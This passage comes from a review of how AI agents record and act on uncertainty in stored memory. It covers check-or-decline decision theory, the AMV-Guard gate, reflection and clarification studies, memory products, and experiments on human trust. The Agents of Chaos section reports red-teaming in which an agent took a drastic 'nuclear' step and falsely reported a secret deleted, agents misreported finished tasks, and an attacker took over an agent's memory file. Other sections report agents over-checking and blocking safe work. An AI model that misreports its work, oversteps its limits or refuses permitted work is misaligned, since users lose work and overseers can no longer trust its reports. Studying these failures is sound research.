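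Changes in the world have the same effect. A correction fitted between March and June will set confidence too high in September if many of the shop's customers are students who move at the start of term. BaRe-Mem's formula can't give recent outcomes more weight, because its final estimate doesn't depend on their order. If an adviser gave 900 right answers out of 1,000 on similar questions and then got the next 100 wrong, its overall record would still be 82% correct. Each run in Feng and colleagues' main experiment had a fixed share of misleading answers, so the experiment didn't test a sudden change.

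A developer can fit the correction only on recent outcomes. But a shop that learns each year whether 100 addresses were correct would have only about 25 outcomes from the last three months, and fewer in each group if it separates students from everyone else.

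## Decision experiments on checking a belief before acting

Suppose a shop has collected enough outcomes to know that the addresses its agent stores with 0.72 confidence are right 72% of the time. The shop still can't tell from that number whether the agent should confirm such an address before shipping. Wang and colleagues show why with their example of a sixty-day-old address. If the parcel contains routine printed documents, a mistake is less trouble than checking, so the agent should send them. If it contains something valuable, the agent should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't. The entry's age, source and confidence are the same in both cases, so the agent can't choose correctly in both using a score computed from the entry alone.

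### When to proceed, check or decline

Let $p$ be the probability that the entry is false, $\theta$ the cost of acting on it if it is, and $\kappa$ the cost of declining. Acting straight away costs $p\theta$ on average. The agent can also pay $c$ for a check that gives the right result with probability $r$, whether the entry is true or false. The check confirms the entry with probability $\pi = (1-p)r + p(1-r)$, and by Bayes' theorem the probability that the entry is false becomes

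$$p^+ = \frac{p(1-r)}{\pi} \ \text{ after a confirmation}, \qquad p^- = \frac{pr}{1-\pi} \ \text{ after a refutation}.$$

The agent then takes the cheaper of acting and declining, so checking costs on average

$$c + \pi\min(p^+\theta,\kappa) + (1-\pi)\min(p^-\theta,\kappa).$$

For the address at 0.72, $p = 0.28$. Say that declining costs 1 unit, that a check costs 0.05, and that it is right 95% of the time. The check then confirms the address with probability 0.698. A confirmation lowers the probability of error to about 0.02, and a refutation raises it to about 0.88. If the agent ships after a confirmation and declines after a refutation, checking costs

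$$0.05 + 0.014\,\theta + 0.302 = 0.352 + 0.014\,\theta.$$

The agent should ship without checking when $\theta$, the loss from a mistake, is below about 1.3, because the expected loss of $0.28\,\theta$ is then lower than that of checking. It should decline without checking when $\theta$ is above about 46, because checking then has an expected loss greater than 1, the loss from declining. Between these values, it should check first.

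If one unit is \$10, a check costs 50 cents and the limits are about \$13 and \$463. The agent should send documents that cost \$4 to replace without a check, check the address for a \$200 camera, and decline to ship a \$1,000 watch. Even after a confirmation, a 2% chance of error remains, and 2% of \$1,000 is \$20, twice the cost of declining. The agent would decline to ship the watch whatever this check showed, so it needs a better check, such as a call from a staff member.

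The limits depend on the quality of the check and on the agent's confidence.

| Confidence in the entry | Reliability of the check | Proceed if a mistake costs less than | Decline if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 95% | 1.3 | 46 |
| 0.72 | 99% | 1.2 | 238 |
| 0.72 | 100% | 1.2 | no limit |
| 0.91 | 95% | 2.1 | 182 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 11.5 | 1,782 |

A more reliable check barely changes the point at which checking becomes worthwhile, but it greatly widens the range in which the agent can act at all. With a perfect check, that range has no upper limit, provided the check costs less than $(1-p)\kappa$, which is 0.72 in this example.

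### Why a check must be able to change the decision

Wang and colleagues prove that a check leaves the expected loss from shipping unchanged when averaged over the check's possible results. For the \$200 camera, the expected loss before any check is $0.28 \times 200 = \$56$. A confirmation would lower it to about \$4 and a refutation would raise it to about \$176, and the probability-weighted average of the two is still \$56. An agent that valued checks by how much they reduce this expected loss, which seems a natural measure, would therefore never pay for one.

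The check helps because the agent can decide not to ship if the check refutes its belief. The average cost, including the check, is about \$6.32, compared with \$10 for declining at once, so checking saves about \$3.68. Wang and colleagues credit this idea, the value of information, to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

For the documents, the expected loss from shipping would be about \$3.52 even if the check refuted the address, which is less than the \$10 loss from declining. The agent would ship either way, so the check would waste 50 cents. Under a rule such as "confirm every address held below 0.8", the agent would pay for this check on every parcel of documents.

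This calculation doesn't account for the new address that a customer will usually give when she says that Elm Street is wrong. The agent can then ship there and needn't decline. Wang and colleagues let an agent propose a new action after a refutation, but their formula for the value of a check assumes that a refutation ends in a refusal. A perfect check that also gave the new address would be worth making whenever $0.28\,\theta$ exceeds 0.05, that is, for mistakes costing more than \$1.80, not \$11.80. At these prices the agent should confirm the address even for the documents. The three regimes remain, but the formula undervalues checks that return the correct answer.

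The value of a check also depends on which source the agent consults. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of memory by the losses it helps an agent avoid. In its example, an agent plans three linked projects, and the third can go ahead only if the first is complete and the second has a valid audit receipt. The agent's memory covers only the first project. The best plan then has an average loss of 1/4. Reading the receipt in an archive reduces this to zero, so the agent should read it if doing so adds a loss of less than 1/4. But if someone has cancelled the receipt since it was archived, the archive won't show the cancellation. Likewise, rereading a customer's original message won't show that she has since moved.

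### How AMV-Guard chooses its checks

AMV-Guard, the program that Wang and colleagues built on this theory, is a gate between an agent's proposed action and its execution. It allows harmless steps, such as searches, and examines only actions that change something or have outside consequences.

The gate first lists the action's premises, the facts that must be true for it to go well. Sending a text message, for example, requires that the contact's stored number be current and that the phone have a mobile connection. A language model proposes premises, and rules add those that follow from the tool's public description. A filter then removes premises that were repeatedly irrelevant in training.

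Next, the gate estimates the probability that each supporting entry is wrong, using features such as the entry's age and source, and corrects the estimate using past cases. It combines these probabilities with the harm that each kind of failure, such as sending a message to the wrong person, would cause.

The gate then calculates the value of every check its budget allows and runs the best one. It updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation until no check is worth running, then approves or declines the action. If a check makes it at least 95% likely that a required premise is false, the gate returns the action to the agent, which can propose another.

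Looking one check ahead is often not enough. If an expensive order depends on two doubtful entries, confirming only one leaves too much risk from the other, so neither check has value alone, but confirming both would let the agent ship the order. When no single check is worthwhile, AMV-Guard looks for a useful pair. On development data, this raised the share of safe actions that it approved from 17% to 100%. The average cost of checks rose from 0.059 to 1.213 because AMV-Guard had made almost no checks without the pair search.

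The gate is also more cautious than the theory requires. In its main settings, it approves an action only if the expected loss is at most 0.5 and the chance of losing more than 0.5 is at most 5%. With the check from the worked example, it would confirm the 0.72 address if a mistake would cost between \$5 and about \$250, and decline the action if a mistake would cost more.

### Results on a simulated phone

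Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard mainly on ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and settings. An agent built on the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B worked through a session and stored facts it observed or the user supplied. In most cases, the researchers then changed the simulated world, for example by giving a contact a new number. The agent continued from memory until it proposed an action with consequences. In some scenarios, the available checks were noisy, contradictory or unavailable.

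The test used 640 such scenarios, each run three times. The table compares AMV-Guard with three simpler policies. The static policy has the same premises and probabilities as AMV-Guard but chooses all its checks in advance instead of revising the choice after each result. The first results column excludes scenarios in which the agent's first proposal was wrong for reasons unrelated to memory, but raw harm includes them.

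| Policy | Harmful actions approved by the gate | Average cost of checks | Scenarios with an approved action | Tasks completed | Raw harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Always check | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| Static policy | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% | 7.03% |

Neither AMV-Guard nor the static policy approved a harmful action, and AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks. Two thirds of the original proposals were harmful, so a gate could safely approve at most a third of them. AMV-Guard approved all of the safe ones, and the remaining 11 points of its 44.17% coverage came from new proposals that the agent made after a check had refuted an entry.

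The policy of always checking ran the most checks but did much worse because it used the results poorly. It had no limit on the risk that remained after checking, so it approved actions based on noisy or conflicting results.

The 7.03% raw harm is more informative than the 0% for a person deciding whether to rely on the agent. In 6.25% of runs, the agent misread the task or proposed the wrong action from the start, and a gate that examines stored beliefs isn't designed to catch these errors.

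With two other models, the gate again approved no harmful actions and cut the cost of checks, by 42% for Qwen3.5-27B and 59% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But with DeepSeek, task completion fell from 74.79% under the static policy to 70.16%, and raw harm rose from 14.27% to 15.78%.

In a separate test of the main argument, Wang and colleagues kept the memory and the action fixed and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. When losses were high, it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. When losses were medium, the two versions behaved identically and let harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases. Taking losses into account doesn't remove risk at every level, because the gate allows some mistakes when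 the loss assigned to them is smaller than the burden of avoiding them, so whoever assigns the losses decides which mistakes it allows.

### A weaker result in other apps

AppWorld is a larger simulation of everyday apps. Wang and colleagues ran 100 tasks in it, each with accurate memory and again with outdated memory. They used only the part of AMV-Guard that decides when to check and when to stop. Each action had a single combined premise and a single combined check, so the test didn't cover the step of listing premises.

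The AMV-Guard gate approved harmful actions in 7.89% of cases, compared with 18.95% for an agent that always proceeded. Its cost was 21% lower than the static policy's (2.090 against 2.655). But it approved only 70.53% of the safe actions. The agent completed 28.0% of its tasks with the gate, 30.5% under the static policy, and 35.5% with no gate. With so few tasks, the differences between AMV-Guard and the static policy could easily be due to chance.

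Checking everything was far more damaging here. It reduced harmful approvals slightly further, to 6.32%, but blocked 45% of safe actions, and the agent completed only 11% of its tasks. An agent's doubts can therefore leave more of its users' work unfinished than its errors would have.

### Missing premises and wrong probabilities

The gate can only check premises on its list. If the list for a parcel includes the address but not whether the customer has cancelled the order, the gate may confirm the address and still approve a useless shipment. No later step can add the missing premise, because the filter only removes premises.

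On ToolSandbox tasks that used familiar tools, the list contained every critical premise and the gate approved no harmful actions. Wang and colleagues then tested three kinds of unfamiliar material, with 160 proposed actions for each.

| Material | Critical premises found | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | 100% | 0% |
| New families of tools | 95.91% | 8.23% |
| Unstructured language | 94.97% | 10.13% |
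| New subject areas and data formats | 92.45% | 15.19% |

Missing fewer than one premise in twelve was enough to cause about one harmful approval in seven. The rules gave little protection because, on their own, they found only 12.58% of the critical premises for new tools and none in unstructured language. So a developer who connects the agent to a new ordering system can't assume the 0% will carry over.

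The gate depends just as heavily on its probabilities. When Wang and colleagues gave it the raw confidence scores, it ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.83% of cases, almost the same rate as with no gate. The worked example shows how this happens. If the agent is 99% confident in the Elm Street address when such addresses are right only 72% of the time, it will ship anything worth less than about \$115 without a check. Shipping a \$100 item unchecked costs \$28 on average, compared with about \$4.90 with a check.

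The opposite mistake, underconfidence, costs less in this example. If such addresses are right 91% of the time but the agent's confidence in them is 0.72, it will check the address for an \$18 item and lose about 27 cents compared with shipping without a check. It will also refuse to ship the \$1,000 watch when checking the address would have saved \$3.69. These losses are small for one order, but they recur on every order of the same kind.

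Correcting the probabilities took relatively little data. With a tenth of the training scenarios, roughly 220, harmful approvals fell to 3.40%, though the gate also rejected 14% of the safe actions. With half of the scenarios, it approved no harmful actions and rejected no safe ones. But the training and test scenarios came from the same simulator and had the same error rates, and a shop's own entries would probably have different ones.

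*Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar calculation for deletion, in which the agent would weigh an entry's expected future use against its uncertainty about that estimate. The proposal is a framework for designing such systems, not a finished algorithm.

### Keeping doubt in the agent's working history

AMV-Guard estimates doubt at the moment of action, but an agent can also record doubt at every step of a task and use it later. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this. Both work on the history of a single task, so they concern beliefs that last minutes, not stored entries that last months.

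In the first, called uncertainty-aware memory, the agent rates its confidence in each action from 0 to 1 and explains its concerns. The rating and the explanation stay in the history it reads before the next step. If it wrote "0.6, I haven't confirmed that this is the right drawer", it may look again before relying on that drawer.

In the second, uncertainty-aware reflection, the agent reconsiders an action when its confidence falls below a threshold, 0.85 by default. The system pauses the proposed action and generates three alternatives, with an instruction to address the stated concerns. It adds up the confidence of matching alternatives and carries out the action with the highest total. If the agent is still unsure and was using only its last five steps, the system loads the full history and tries again.

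Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with ReAct, a standard design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. They used 140 household tasks in ALFWorld and 140 shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. The calibration error in the table is the ECE of the agent's confidence at its last step.

| Method | ALFWorld, tasks solved | WebShop, tasks solved | ALFWorld, calibration error | WebShop, calibration error |
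|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Reconsider every step | 66.4% | 33.4% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| Keep doubt in the history | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.109 | 0.185 |
| Reconsider doubtful steps | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.205 | 0.209 |
| Both methods together | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.174 | 0.188 |

Keeping doubt in the history greatly improved calibration, but the agent solved only three more tasks in each test. When it reconsidered doubtful steps, it solved 13 more in each, so most of the gain in performance came when doubt triggered a specific response. Reconsidering every step helped less than reconsidering only the doubtful ones, which suggests that the confidence scores helped identify some of the steps that needed it.

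#### What reconsidering can break

On ALFWorld, the combined method solved 20 tasks that ReAct had failed and failed 5 that ReAct had solved. (These are 14.3% and 3.6% of all 140 tasks, although the paper describes the percentages as shares of ReAct's failures and successes.) In one of the five, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but its confidence fell just below the threshold. It reconsidered, began to suspect that the pen was a pencil, and searched a drawer until it ran out of steps.

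Reconsidering could also make the agent more confident in a mistake. Its confidence often rose more in tasks it failed than in those it solved, partly because it tended to start the successful ones with high confidence. In some hard cases, the agent began with justified doubt, produced a plausible but wrong explanation, and acted on it with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". A rise in confidence after reflection is therefore weak evidence that the agent has resolved the problem.

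The threshold determines how often the agent reconsiders a step. In a separate series of runs with the full history available, the agent reconsidered 35.5% of its steps at a threshold of 0.85 and solved 87.9% of the tasks. At 0.90 it reconsidered 77.3% of its steps and solved 92.1% of the tasks, about six more. At 0.95 it reconsidered still more steps but solved only 90.0% of the tasks.

In terms of the three regimes, reflection is a check with its own reliability and resource use. It can be quite reliable when the agent has reasoned badly about facts in its history. But if an address became outdated without any sign in the text, reflection is no better than chance, so it isn't worth using, however few resources it takes.

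### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

A single confidence score also can't show what an agent should do about its uncertainty. An agent may report 0.5 because a shop sells forty similar shirts, in which case it should search more carefully, or because the customer never mentioned a size, in which case it should ask her. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report two numbers at each step. One is its confidence that the action will help, given its understanding of the task. The other is its request uncertainty, which is 0 if the request determines everything that matters, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference she didn't state, and 1 if essential details are missing. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent has to ask for clarification.

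Matsnev made half of the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld vague, for example by shortening an instruction to "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full instruction. Matsnev tested each method on 100 tasks per benchmark with each of five models. The baseline reports a single confidence score and doesn't keep it in the history.

Matsnev scored the agent's questions by F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that were needed) with recall (the share of vague tasks the agent asked about). The table shows the ALFWorld results.

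| Model | F1, baseline | F1, doubt kept in history | F1, two numbers | Tasks solved, baseline | Tasks solved, two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.367 | 0.538 | 0.638 | 36.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.722 | 54.0% | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.087 | 0.383 | 0.667 | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.639 | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.722 | 27.1% | 28.4% |

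Reporting two numbers gave the highest F1 for four of the five models in ALFWorld and all five in WebShop. Its average F1 was 0.68 in ALFWorld and 0.46 in WebShop, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for the baseline.

Because half of the tasks were vague, an agent that asked about every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.67. The method's average F1 barely beat that in ALFWorld and fell well short of it in WebShop. However, F1 penalizes needless questions only lightly, and a customer who had to confirm every clear order would judge the always-asking agent much more harshly.

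The DeepSeek model shows that excess doubt can hurt performance. It asked questions on about 93% of the vague tasks but also, judging by its precision and accuracy, on about two thirds of the clear ones, compared with about two fifths under the baseline. It solved 22.9% of all tasks, compared with 54.0% under the baseline. With the threshold raised to 0.75, it asked fewer needless questions and missed no more of the vague tasks, but it still solved only 34.8% of all tasks. The same change made GPT-5.1 almost stop asking, and its recall fell from 0.484 to 0.037. Developers would therefore have to set the threshold separately for each model.

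Matsnev also suspects that reporting doubt uses up effort that the agent needs for the task. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was clear but little about what to do. The average success rate across all models and five benchmarks was 28.6% for the baseline, 27.8% with doubt kept in the history and 27.0% with the two numbers. With about 2,500 tasks per method, differences this small could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's drop from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulations of real websites is less likely to be due to chance, though each task was run only once.

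Keeping doubt in the history also didn't make confidence reliable in these tests. With GPT-5.1, every method was overconfident on every benchmark, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Zhang and colleagues reported errors of 0.109 and 0.185 for the same technique. Their tests used different tasks and perhaps different models, so a developer can't rely on the lower errors without measuring calibration again.

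Matsnev's two numbers, request uncertainty and action confidence, don't cover a stored belief that has gone out of date. "Send six mugs to my address" is a clear request when the shop has one address on file, and the agent can be sure that filling in the order form will advance the task. It would report low uncertainty and high confidence while sending the mugs to the customer's old address on Elm Street.

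## Evidence from deployed agents and the people who rely on them

Most businesses will rent a memory system from a company such as Cloudflare, or use the one that comes with ChatGPT or Claude, rather than build their own. Their agents can then record only the kinds of doubt that the product can store. The companies' documentation describes this, but it is evidence of a product's design, not its accuracy. None of the product documents discussed here compares the confidence stored with a belief to whether the belief is correct.

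### What memory products record

Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service that sorts what it extracts from conversations into facts, events, instructions and tasks. Each fact gets a topic key, such as "shipping address". When a new fact arrives under the same key, the service marks the old one as superseded. It keeps the old version in the history, but a search returns the latest.

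Cloudflare describes no confidence value for memory entries. Suppose a customer writes, "I may be moving to Oak Avenue, not sure yet", and the extraction model records Oak Avenue as her shipping address. The new address then replaces Elm Street, just as it would if she had confirmed the move. The service also stores every original message word for word and searches those messages, so the words "not sure yet" may still reach the model that writes the answer. If nothing in memory matches a question, the service returns an empty answer. This prevents some made-up answers, but an outdated address still matches a question about the address.

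*The accuracy promise*, from the database company SurrealDB, describes a more elaborate design that gives each attribute a confidence value and stores trust in the source separately. A new claim with low confidence can't replace a stronger belief. The system writes an "uncertainty" record instead, and it does the same when a conversation contradicts a document. A fact that a model derives from other entries keeps a link to them and gets a lower default trust than a user's own statement.

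Under these rules, the system would keep Elm Street after the remark about Oak Avenue and record an open question beside it. If an agent had written five notes about the failure of API X, a program could also use the links to trace all five to the same three timeouts. But the design needs a sensible ranking of sources. When a user contradicts a curated document, SurrealDB keeps the document's version and records the clash. This suits a returns policy but not a customer's address, because the customer is a more reliable source for that than last year's customer list.

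Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets Claude read and edit plain text files. These files can contain a date or the word "probably", but the format requires neither. Claude automatically receives an instruction to check the files before doing anything else. Anthropic advises developers to delete files that have gone unread for a long time. This saves space, but how often a file is read is a poor guide to whether it is true, since an agent might read an outdated address every week and never read a correct birthplace. Anthropic's advice for long software projects is more useful here. The agent should mark a feature as complete only after a full test, not when it has written the code, so that the entry records something the agent has observed.

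Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that memory goes out of date. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, memory stores accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. A "dream" is a background job that reads a store together with up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value. This is another round of consolidation, which often removed hedges in Kwon's tests, but it leaves the old store intact, so a person can compare the two and reject the new one. If someone moves and no session mentions it, a dream can't detect the change.

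Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also writes notes for itself that users can open and edit. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions and recommends regular reviews. An Anthropic support page suggests deleting stale instructions every three months because they are worse than none. TEPA's simulated agents likewise did worse with a memory full of expired tools than with no memory.

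ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, stored separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that these tended to become wrong or irrelevant over time. A newer system, which OpenAI released in 2026, rewrites memories in the background. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI tests this on prompts whose right answer changes over time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that accuracy in the company's internal tests rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the new one.

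That halves the share of wrong answers, though about a quarter of answers are still wrong on prompts that OpenAI chose itself. The figures measure only accuracy, not whether the system was less sure of the answers it got wrong. The Singapore example is also an easy case of information going out of date, because a trip has an end date, unlike a home address.

Otherwise, both companies rely on users to catch errors. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can report a memory as wrong or outdated and can sometimes see which sources contributed to a response, although the list may leave out some factors. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that users can see, edit and delete everything Claude remembers about them. This is a good check on a personal assistant, because users can recognize errors about themselves, such as a wrong address. Staff at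 a shop with ten thousand customers can't do the same for customer records, so they need some indication of which entries to examine.

### An agent's audit of its own claims

An agent could provide that indication by checking whether its own claims are true. *Your AI Says 'I'm Fairly Confident.' The Correlation With Accuracy Is 0.09* (Reyes, 2026) recounts a post by Hazel_OC, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Hazel_OC reportedly logged 200 of its own consecutive factual claims, noted the wording of each, such as "I believe" or "likely", and checked whether each was true. The reported correlation between wording and truth was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

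An agent reported this figure about its own performance, and a blog repeated it. Reyes says nobody can independently verify it. The agent also appears to have graded its own claims, like the doctor in Roush's entry who judged his own diagnoses. The claims came from its conversations and may not have been stored beliefs.

Even if the number is right, it doesn't establish the blog's conclusion that hedging is noise. With 200 claims, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.23, so the sample is too small to tell whether hedging carries any signal. Small correlations can also be useful. In the store of 100 entries with tags of 0.9 and 0.6, the correlation between tag and truth is only 0.16, yet the tags help a reviewer find errors. A correlation of 0.09 would be a weak signal. If 46 of the agent's 200 claims were wrong and 80 were hedged, it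 would put about 22 errors among the hedged claims, compared with 18 if hedging and truth were unrelated.

The post also reports that extra checks cut the agent's error rate from 23% to 8%. The agent looked for a source before making a claim, which caught 34% of the errors. It then answered the same question again from scratch and compared the results, which caught another 19%. These figures are inconsistent, because if the two checks together caught 53% of all errors, the rate would fall to about 11%, not 8%. The third part of the method scored each claim from 0 to 100, but Reyes describes that as a diagnosis, not a correction.

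Reyes's account of the surviving errors is more plausible. In these cases, either the source was wrong or the model misread it the same way each time. Answering twice can't reveal such an error because both answers repeat it, just as ten samples from one outdated note all give Elm Street.

### What logged memory files can show

Better records come from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which researchers could watch the agents. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make the agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a model to email, chat, files and memory. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could edit its long-term memory file (MEMORY.md), its daily log and its own operating instructions.

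In one case, a researcher named Natalie gave Ash, an agent she didn't own, a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more requests from Natalie, it reset its local email account and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there, because the reset had only cut off Ash's own access. The next day Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" in a published post about the incident.

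Ash inferred success from having carried out an action. It could have avoided the false report by checking the provider's mailbox once. Other agents also reported tasks as finished when the state of the system contradicted their reports. When a researcher asked another agent, Jarvis, for all emails from a twelve-hour period, it listed six. When he asked it to cross-check, it found 18. Asking it to look again was enough in that case because the missing evidence was still available.

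Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out subtasks on their own but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person. The researchers looked for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often failures happen, so the study can't support an error rate for deployed agents. It does show that an agent can report something false without expressing any doubt.

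Agents of Chaos also published a record of its agents' notes, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026). It covers 707 edits that three agents made to text files over 22 days and 335 sessions, including 71 writes to MEMORY.md. Readers can see when an agent made an edit and what the file contained before and after.

Such a log has gaps. During an attack on Ash's identity on 11 February, the agent rewrote its whole memory file, MEMORY.md, twice within ten minutes. After the second rewrite, the file still gave the agent's name as "Amber" and was under the attacker's control. The agent became Ash again in a separate session, but the log contains no rewrite of the file for that session, so the snapshots show the takeover without the recovery.

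The log doesn't mark entries as true or false either. To use it for calibration, researchers would have to record any hedge in each factual statement and compare the statement with independent evidence from the same moment. For example, they could check a statement that Ash had deleted the email against the provider's mailbox. This would test stored beliefs, but the test would be limited because all the notes came from three agents, whose errors would be related, and people were deliberately misleading those agents.

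### How people read an AI's confidence

Staff who work with an agent usually see its replies, not its logs, so it matters how well people can judge reliability from replies alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o for trivia questions.

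People who read the models' ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was between 0.59 and 0.60, about the same as for the tags in the 100-entry store. The models' token probabilities, which the participants didn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. So the token probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations left out.

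People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% right, and participants had no way to know that the set was unusually hard.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their actual confidence. People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement like "I am not sure that the answer is [B]", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

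An explanation's wording becomes useful if it depends on the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as those that expressed doubt when confidence was low. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. But no participant used a system that adjusted its wording to its confidence, and people might respond differently once they had learned how such a system behaved.

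#### Learning to correct a biased score

People can also learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. The participants judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so only its confidence could help participants judge its answers. Each person saw one of four kinds of AI for 50 rounds.

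| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for both overconfidence and underconfidence. When the overconfident AI gave an answer with 70% confidence, it was right only about a quarter of the time, and most participants learned to reject such answers. People found it much harder to adjust when the AI's confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% of people still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

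Li and Steyvers model the learning with the curve used in Platt scaling, which here converts the AI's stated confidence into the participant's estimate of the probability that the AI is right. The curve multiplies the log-odds of the stated confidence by $w$, which represents how strongly the participant responds to it, and adds $b$, which represents her general trust in the AI. After each round, both parameters change in proportion to the error in her estimate. At the start, $b$ averaged 0.60 and $w$ averaged 0.69. With those values, a participant reads a stated 90% as about 89% and a stated 50% as about 65%.

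The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly (the distributions used imply an AUROC above 0.99), and participants got feedback after every judgement, which a shop's staff seldom do. Staff could learn far less from tags as weak as those in the 100-entry store. Even entries tagged 0.6 are true more often than not, so someone who had to mark each entry true or false would mark them all true and ignore the tags. The tags become useful only when that person can choose which entries to check.

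#### Effects on reliance

Researchers often measure whether people rely on an AI too much by letting them answer first, showing them the AI's answer, and letting them change their own. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance as how often they fail to switch when it is right. Both rates cover only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. A display that makes people switch more often will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance unless it also helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

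There is some evidence that showing an AI's confidence level can help people judge when to rely on it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more overall, and their reliance also better matched whether it was correct. Detailed explanations didn't immediately change how much people relied on it.

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI expressed and could stay there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether their decisions were correct weakened the effect. If a shop asks an employee to review an overconfident agent, the agent's confidence scores can make her surer of her own judgement, so her review may be less independent than the shop expects.

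None of these experiments tested confidence in an agent's memory. Participants judged answers to questions, not whether a two-month-old note was still true. Results for memory could be better or worse. A customer who sees her own old address will spot the error at once, whatever confidence is shown with it, but an employee who sees a stranger's address has even less information to judge it by than someone reading an explanation of a physics problem.

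### A reviewer with time for forty checks

Suppose an employee has time to check 40 of the 100 entries. If she checks the 40 tagged 0.6, she will find 16 of the 31 errors, compared with about 12 in a random 40. The advantage depends on how many entries she can check. With time for 10, she would find four errors on average instead of about three. With time for 80, she would find about 26 instead of 25, because she would also have to check most of the 0.9 group.

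She should still not assume that the other 60 entries are safe. Their tags of 0.9 would lead her to expect six errors, but they contain 15. Correcting the 16 errors she found raises the share of true entries in the store from 69% to 85%. The tags alone don't change that share. They justify 75% confidence in these 60 entries and 60% in the ones she checked, which still averages 69% across the store.

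She may also want to check an entry at 0.9 before one at 0.6 if a mistake about it would be expensive.

The employee has to check some entries in the 0.9 group to learn that it contains more errors than its tag implies. If she checks 30 entries from the 0.6 group and 10 random entries from the 0.9 group, she finds 14.5 errors on average, 1.5 fewer than if she took all 40 from the 0.6 group. She would find two or three errors among the 10, where the tag implies one. One afternoon of this proves little, but after a year she would have a usable estimate of the 0.9 group's error rate.

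### When self-assessment should raise trust

The employee's results suggest what she should ask of an agent before its confidence changes how much she relies on it.

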